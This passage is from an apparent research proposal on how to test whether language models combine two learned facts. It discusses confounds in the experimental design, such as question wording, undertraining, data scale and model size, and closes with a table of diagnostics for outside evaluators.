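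A model might also know both facts but misunderstand a poorly worded two-step question. Researchers should therefore ask each question in several wordings, ask for the single facts in the same style, and average the results over the wordings instead of choosing the best one. Allen-Zhu tried other attributes, wordings and answer formats for the two-step test, and accuracy stayed near chance.

Models that have had only pretraining raise a harder problem, because they have learned to continue text, not to answer correctly. Chan and colleagues gave 13 such models 7,600 prompts that had a valid conclusion and 7,600 similar prompts that didn't. In one pair, both prompts say that Sam makes dinner if Ann has lunch. The first adds that Ann had lunch, so it follows that Sam made dinner. The second adds that Sam made dinner, which doesn't imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed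 both prompts with the remaining clause. Chan and colleagues argue that this counts as a reasoning error only if the model was trying to answer correctly.

The 500 spare people are meant to reduce this problem. All the models would get the same brief fine-tuning on questions about them, including two-step questions with and without written steps. This gives even the unexposed models some practice at combining facts, but all the models get the same amount, so the practice alone can't explain a difference between them. The fine-tuning has to be light, because when Karmim and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters on two-step questions, its accuracy on single facts about held-out people fell to 1%. The researchers should therefore retest the single facts afterwards.

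A model may also fail because its training went badly, even though its design could solve the task. Sesodia and colleagues' 32-layer network, for example, learned its task only at a lower learning rate. Each design therefore needs its own search for a good learning rate. Chen and colleagues went further, fitting a separate training recipe for each design.

Stopping too early could have the same effect. Kohli's model memorised its training examples after about 100 passes through the data but needed thousands more to combine the set-aside facts. Even the billion-parameter models in the proposed experiment would train on each biography only about 1,000 times. The basic, looped and deeper models at the smallest size should therefore continue for another 5,000 passes through the invented text. With five runs of each model on both versions of the text, the extra training would take about 500 chip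 hours. If the deeper model also improved late, its failure at the normal stopping point would not be evidence against its architecture.

When Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, those with more loops overfitted less. The proposed experiment also repeats its training data many times, so a looped model might combine facts better just because it has learned them in a less brittle way. Researchers running the experiment can check this by comparing how well the models recall single facts when the wording is new.

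Differences in training examples can also be mistaken for differences in design. Massoli and colleagues compared two of Kohli's released models, one trained with a fixed number of loops and one with a varying number. The second solved long chains in fewer passes, but it had trained on chains of up to 22 steps, compared with 13 for the first. Massoli and colleagues then retrained both kinds of model on the same chains. Varying the number of loops saved at most one pass on short chains and required up to one extra pass on the longest.

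More experts or layers could fail to help because the models have too little text for their parameters. Nakamura and colleagues found that maths performance was best at about 20 tokens per stored parameter, but the proposed models with more experts would get only five. The researchers should therefore also train these models and the deeper ones on four times the text at the smallest size. Another useful control would be a wider model that does as much computation as the deeper one. If the wider model did equally well, the deeper model's advantage would come from the extra computation and not from doing it in sequence. With five runs of each, these controls would take about 270 chip hours.

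Finally, some effects may appear only in much larger models. Allen-Zhu could hardly tell most architectures apart at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but differences became clear with ten times as much text. In Chen's experiments, a model that gained layers during training was 1.55 times as compute-efficient as a standard transformer at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times as efficient at 1.2 × 10²¹. A null result at a billion parameters would therefore rule out only a large effect at that size.

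Small experiments with the right examples can sometimes reveal such effects early. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, Allen-Zhu's invented tasks showed several of the differences that later appeared at 8 billion. This is the main reason to expect that the proposed experiment's results could apply to larger models, though Allen-Zhu's results predicted which design would do better, not how large a gap would remain.

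### What an outside evaluator can do

Someone who can't train models can still learn a lot by asking the same questions in several ways. They would first ask for each fact separately, then for the combination, and finally for the combination with filler, with all the facts in the prompt, or with written steps.

| What removes most of the errors | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | Recalling a fact about something the model has just worked out |
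| Filler | Too little parallel computation |
| Written steps but not filler | Too few steps in sequence |
| None of these | Misunderstood question, or the model doesn't know which steps to take |

These patterns show where the model fails, but not why. A model that performs too few steps in sequence may have too few layers, or training may not have taught it to use the layers it has. The evaluator also needs to know that the model doesn't produce hidden reasoning before its "direct" answer, which is hard to confirm for commercial models.

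Models with public parameters allow a test of exposure. An evaluator could fine-tune one on combined statements about half of a set of well-known people and test it on the other half. Using well-known people avoids teaching the model new facts, which might be harder for it to combine than facts from pretraining. The Pythia models allow a comparison of sizes without any training, and the smallest need little hardware. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter version and ran its models on either a laptop or a server. But models that small will fail most reasoning tests, so they are more useful for checking the method than for measuring the gap.
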